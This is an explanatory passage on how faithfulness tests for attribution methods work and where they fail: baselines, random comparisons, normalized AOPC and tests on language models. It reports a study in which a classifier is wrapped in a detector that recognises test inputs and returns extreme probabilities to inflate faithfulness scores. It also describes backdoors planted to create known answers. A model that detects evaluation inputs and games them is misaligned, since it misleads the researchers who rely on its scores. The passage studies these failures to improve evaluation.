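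DFAX scored best by a wide margin without querying the classifier while computing its feature scores. It takes the classifier's existing predictions for a dataset and gives a feature a high score if its value is more typical of the predicted class than of the others. An attribution method can therefore do well on these tests without examining how the model responds to changes in its input. Li and Ting chose every method's settings by its deletion and insertion scores on separate validation cases, so the comparison shows how well each method can do when tuned for these tests.

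Samek and colleagues had already included random orders in 2015, and maps based on gradients did worse than random on SUN397, a collection of scenes. The researchers suggest that these images were too unlike the classifier's training data for its gradients to be informative. On test images from the collection the classifier was trained on, gradient maps beat random, at least over the first steps. The researchers also point out that a gradient shows which small changes would alter the output, while the test destroys whole regions.

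The differences can be modest in text too. On the Evidence Inference dataset, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* reports a comprehensiveness of 0.16 for LIME and 0.05 for randomly selected words. When only the selected words were kept, the probability fell by 0.15 for LIME and 0.21 for randomly selected words.

In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on a neural network that predicts grocery sales from the previous 90 days, and tested whether the difference from random could be due to chance. The network covers 174,685 series, each for one item in one shop, and Kechyn drew 30 at random for the tests. The deletion test measured how far the forecast moved as inputs were removed, and the insertion test measured how far it remained from the original forecast as they were restored. There was no class to choose,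 and overshooting the original forecast counted as an error.

| Test | Average advantage over random order | Standard deviation across series | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero if the attribution were no better than random. Both results held up when Kechyn repeated the tests with five different random samples of background data. This is good evidence that the rankings contain some information about the forecaster.

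It is much weaker evidence about any one forecast, as Kechyn acknowledges. If the advantages followed a bell curve with these averages and spreads, the attribution would do worse than random on about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. The tests also appear to have ranked inputs by a version of SHAP, because the results depended on its background sample. Kechyn mainly proposes a different calculation, which reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order and records how the forecast changes, so the tests do not directly show that those group contributions are faithful.

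Beating a random order does not rule out leakage or encoding either. In the case with x₁ = 0.2, a random order averages an insertion score of 0.425 for the true label, and the leaky ranking beats it with 0.4625. In the record with 50 features, a random order averages a deletion score of 0.70. The ranking that puts height first scores 0.512, so it looks almost perfect by comparison, even though height has no effect on the model.

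## What else can raise a deletion or insertion score without faithfulness?

The ranking that put height first got a good deletion score because the fever reading came second. Scores can also rise because of factors other than the ranking, such as the value that replaces a removed feature or how the model responds to inputs with many features missing.

### The baseline value can decide which method wins

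Suppose a risk score adds 2 points for each earlier admission and 1 point for each medicine. A patient with one admission and three medicines scores 5. If the deletion test replaces removed values with zero, removing the medicines lowers the score by 3 and removing the admission lowers it by 2, so the best ranking puts the medicines first. If the test instead replaces them with the hospital's averages of 0.2 admissions and 2 medicines, removing the medicines lowers the score by 1 and removing the admission lowers it by 1.6, so the best ranking puts the admission first.

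For any linear model, replacing the value xᵢ with a baseline bᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ),

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The ranking with the best deletion score sorts the features by this quantity. It can therefore change with the baseline even though the model and the patient stay the same.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that when features are replaced with zeros, the best order follows wᵢxᵢ, which is how Integrated Gradients and RISE rank the features of a linear model. The paper also considers a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it, and concludes that plain gradients, which rank by wᵢ, are then the best method. The direction of this result appears to be wrong. The noise is positive on average, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and reversing the gradient order gives the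 lowest deletion score. The paper's broader point still holds, because the best ranking no longer depends on the patient's values.

Picard and colleagues used the deletion test to score more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test with 11 baselines, including zeros, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one baseline to another, so someone could make a favoured method look better by choosing the baseline.

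The insertion rankings changed much less with the baseline, which is surprising because in a linear model the best insertion and deletion rankings depend on the baseline in exactly the same way. The likely reason is that the insertion test starts from an image made entirely of baseline values. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the closest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. Whatever the baseline, a method does well on insertion if the first few pixels it inserts make the image familiar again, so agreement between baselines doesn't show that the rankings are right. The insertion rankings were less stable on a vision transformer, which processes an image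 as a grid of patches.

A good baseline would remove information without making the image unfamiliar. None of the existing baselines did both. For most of them, the network still predicted a class with high confidence when the input contained only baseline values. Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve this either. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow, so the evidence stays in the image.

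Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline for each network. They take an image with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, then adjust it until the inputs to the network's final layer are as close to zero as possible. This baseline removed information with less loss of familiarity than existing baselines. But some of the improvement follows from how the baseline is constructed, because the measure of familiarity also relies on the network's internal activations. The correct ranking of methods is also unknown in these experiments, so they can't show that the new baseline ranks methods correctly.

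Other researchers had suggested subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area to get a more stable score. Picard and colleagues found that the rankings still depended on the baseline. Møller and colleagues use this difference to grade Ra-NEM, their method for optimizing both areas, and report that the ranking of methods appears stable. These are their results for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network (higher is better):

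| Baseline | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Zeros for deletion, blur for insertion | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |

The first three rows support them, but in the last row, which comes from their main results, Integrated Gradients ranks ahead of RISE. Ra-NEM ranks first in every row, though its lead over RISE falls from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur.

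### Raising the score on purpose

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on what a model does when it receives only the selected words, or everything except those words. Real documents rarely look like either, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* exploits this difference. (Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure loses its value once people start aiming for it.)

The trick is to wrap an existing classifier in a detector that recognizes the test. For movie reviews, the detector distinguishes five kinds of input: a whole review, an explanation for either of the two classes, and a review that lacks the explanation for either class. The wrapper then chooses its answer:

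- For a whole review, it returns the original model's prediction.
- For an explanation of the positive class, it returns a 100% probability of "positive".
- For a review without its positive explanation, it returns a 0% probability of "positive".

The negative class works in the same way. As long as the detector recognizes whole reviews, they get the same predictions and explanations as before, but the scores change dramatically. In the table, each explanation is the top 10% of the words in a review:

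| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Same, with wrapper | Sum of both tests | Same, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The paper reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better on both tests. The two scores then add up to the probability of the predicted class given the explanation alone, minus its probability given the rest of the text, so their sum can't exceed 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LIME with the wrapper reached a sum of 1.00.

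With the wrapper, random words score about twice as high as LIME does without it. The paper reports the same scores for random words on both datasets, so one set may be a copying error, but the wrapper raises the other explanations' scores by almost as much.

The detector makes the wrapped model's confidence collapse when the selected words are missing, but it has no influence on the predictions for whole reviews. The scores therefore measure real behaviour, but on inputs that the model would never receive in use.

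This kind of manipulation requires control over the model. It matters most when researchers publish a new model and cite its high scores as evidence that its explanations are more faithful. Someone comparing attribution methods on a fixed model can't use it.

Møller and colleagues leave the model unchanged and optimize the attribution. They consider a high score a legitimate goal if the two curves capture a desirable property. In their view, the best possible insertion curve gives the most accurate explanation at every size, while many other methods look for the most accurate explanation at a single size. They also train with three different baselines to guard against overfitting to one version of the test.

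Two further checks support Ra-NEM. When they randomized the explained network's weights, the new attributions had an average rank correlation of only 0.051 with the originals, so the maps depend on what the network has learned. They also measured how much of an image they had to replace before the predicted class changed:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| RISE | 24.2% | 43.8% |
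| Integrated Gradients | 31.3% | 53.2% |

This second check removes pixels in order and replaces them with zeros, which is close to what Ra-NEM trains for. Neither check tests how the network computes its output when most of the image is missing. A network may respond strangely to such images even if nobody has built in a detector, and a method that optimizes the score could exploit those responses.

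### The right output by another route

Zhang and McMillan (2025) show that this happens in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They wrote a search procedure that optimizes the insertion curve for one image at a time. It adjusts five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, to raise the network's score for the class it originally predicted. The average of the five masks is the attribution map.

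The maps got the highest insertion scores in the study on every network, but the worst deletion scores on ImageNet. The pixels that restore a prediction fastest are therefore not necessarily the ones whose removal destroys it.

Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the network was still using the same internal computation. Each layer of a convolutional network consists of channels that respond to different patterns. For each photograph, they switched off channels near the end of the network one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the predicted class's probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

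ρ = insertion area with the channels off / insertion area with them on.

A low ρ means that the score depends on the channels behind the original prediction. A high ρ suggests that the network has reached the same answer by another route, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. These are some of their results on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
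|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted search | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Search with strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Search with looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

The unrestricted search keeps about 80% of its score when the channels are switched off, while Grad-CAM and RISE keep around 40%. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 left every method's score almost unchanged, so the drop depends on which channels are switched off.

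Zhang and McMillan found even clearer evidence by using the search on a completely black picture to try to make the network detect each of 999 categories. Depending on the network, the search succeeded for between 92.8% and 100% of the categories. The baseline in this test is a different shade from the black picture, so the mask itself can create a pattern that the network recognizes. Optimizing the insertion score can therefore produce strong evidence for a class from a picture that contains no evidence for it.

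Their repair, ClipGrad, cancels any part of a search step that would push one of the network's internal activations further from its value for the original photograph. A looser version only stops the search from increasing activations that were inactive for the original photograph. With the strict version, success on the black picture fell to 0.1% or less, and insertion scores on ImageNet remained slightly higher than those of existing methods.

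Zhang and McMillan did not test Ra-NEM. It learns one rule from thousands of images instead of running a new search for each one, which may make it less able to exploit a network's reaction to a particular picture. But its varied baselines do not guarantee that it avoids rerouting, which still occurred in Zhang and McMillan's main experiments even though their search drew a new background colour at every step.

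The measure ρ also has limits. It uses the computation on the whole image as the correct reference, although removing any pixels changes that computation to some degree. Switching off channels also puts the network in an unnatural state. For a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan switched off image patches instead, and the resulting ratio was nearly the same for the unrestricted search (0.453) as for two established methods (0.467 and 0.462).

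The tests can also give conflicting results. One version of ClipGrad had a ρ of 0.424 on VGG16, close to the other methods, but succeeded for 95.2% of the categories on the black picture. Zhang and McMillan recommend adding such a check before treating a high insertion score as evidence of faithfulness, but they don't give a value of ρ that separates acceptable scores from suspicious ones.

### Comparing scores between models

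Scores for different models can be hard to compare even when every attribution is correct. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two linear models, each with four features equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. Each weight is the correct attribution for its feature.

AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve. It is the average fall in the output as the test removes features one at a time. Removing the most important features first gives comprehensiveness, measured here along the whole curve and not just at one cut-off:

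first model: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75

second model: (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

The second model scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature, not because its attribution is more faithful.

The way features combine matters as well. Edin and colleagues compare two models in which one pair of features contributes 0.7 and another pair contributes 0.3. In the OR model, either member of a pair is enough for its contribution. In the AND model, both must be present. The table gives the limits for any ranking of the features:

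| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst ranking for the AND model scores higher than the best ranking for the OR model, so comparing raw scores would favour the AND model's explanations regardless of how they ranked the features.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each score between the limits for that model and input:

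normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The correct attributions for both linear models now score 1. An AOPC of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for the first linear model and about 0.64 for the second.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of the words. A text of 12 words has about 479 million orders, so longer texts need a shortcut. Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but for news articles they kept 1,000.

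Edin and colleagues tested language models on sentiment, news and inference tasks. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be near the maximum for the first but poor for the second. Normalizing the scores substantially changed which models ranked as most faithful, but mostly kept the order of attribution methods. They also found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC between models and may therefore have drawn the wrong conclusions.

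A normalized score of 1 means only that no better-scoring ranking was found. Zhang and McMillan's results show that the best-scoring ranking may exploit the model's reaction to incomplete inputs. Normalization puts models on a common scale, but it doesn't remove that problem or prevent someone from adding a detector.

### Language models and the number of words kept

The tests so far rank features by score, so at each step they keep the same number of features for every method. Some tests for language models use the scores directly, including Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which are softer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, and Soft-NC removes it with that probability. Both then compare the model's next-token probabilities with those it gives for the full text. They are meant to avoid sharp cut-offs and to use the sizes of the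 scores as well as their order.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out a flaw in this approach: a method with higher scores on average keeps more words. They measured the effect on movie reviews with Llama:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
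| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second, presumably because they left the model with most of the evidence. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, came first but also kept about three times as many words as most of the others.

Their solution is to compare methods at the same expected share of kept words, π. They raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals π:

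(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π,

where s₁ to sₘ are the scores of the m words. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The order is the same, but the first method keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 1.07. For π = 0.5, the first needs no change and the second needs α = 0.5, which makes its scores identical to the first method's. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

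The adjustment leaves a score of exactly zero unchanged for any positive α, so a method that gives zero to half of the words can never keep more than half of them.

Huang and Chan tested the adjusted scores on the language models Llama and Mistral, with three classification and two text-generation datasets. Random scores now came last on both models under the sufficiency version, as they should, but under the comprehensiveness version they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the tasks require a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important words badly.

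Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them its lead depends entirely on BoolQ, where it scored 2.398. Scores can exceed 1 because removing some words may change the predictions more than blanking out the whole text does. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages about 0.55 on that model, behind Value Zeroing and attention weights at about 0.57. Controlling the number of words eliminates a clear source of unfairness, but one dataset with much larger values can still make an average across datasets misleading.

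### Checks against known answers

The black picture is a useful test because we know in advance that it contains no evidence for any class. Edin and colleagues' linear models have the same advantage, since their weights give the correct attributions. We don't have known correct attributions for real networks, but researchers can set up cases where we do.

A backdoor is a rule that someone introduces into a network through its training data. For example, a researcher could add a small yellow square to some of the training photographs and label all of them "bus". If the trained network predicts "bus" whenever the square appears, and makes its usual prediction when the square is absent, an explanation of "bus" for a marked photograph should highlight the square.

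Two scores can describe how well it does so. Soundness is the share of highlighted features that are important, and completeness is the share of important features that are highlighted. Suppose the square covers 100 pixels, and a method highlights 200, 80 of them inside the square. Its soundness is 40% and its completeness is 80%. A method can trade one for the other by highlighting more or fewer pixels, so neither score is enough alone.

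Even with a planted rule, we may not know exactly which features the network uses. It may have learned to respond to one edge of the square, and a faithful method that highlighted only that edge would then be scored as incomplete. Covering parts of the square and checking how the prediction changes would help show whether this has happened. A small square is also easier to find than evidence scattered across a discharge note, so a method that finds the square might still miss the scattered evidence.

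Images where the correct attribution is known can test the scores as well as the attributions. Suppose the planted square is black, and the deletion test replaces removed pixels with black. Removing the square's pixels then leaves the picture unchanged, so the correct ranking gets no credit for putting them first. A ranking that starts with the pixels around the square may score better, because blackening them hides the square's outline. If the square were yellow, or the test replaced pixels with something other than black, removing the square would change the picture, and the correct ranking could get credit for finding it.
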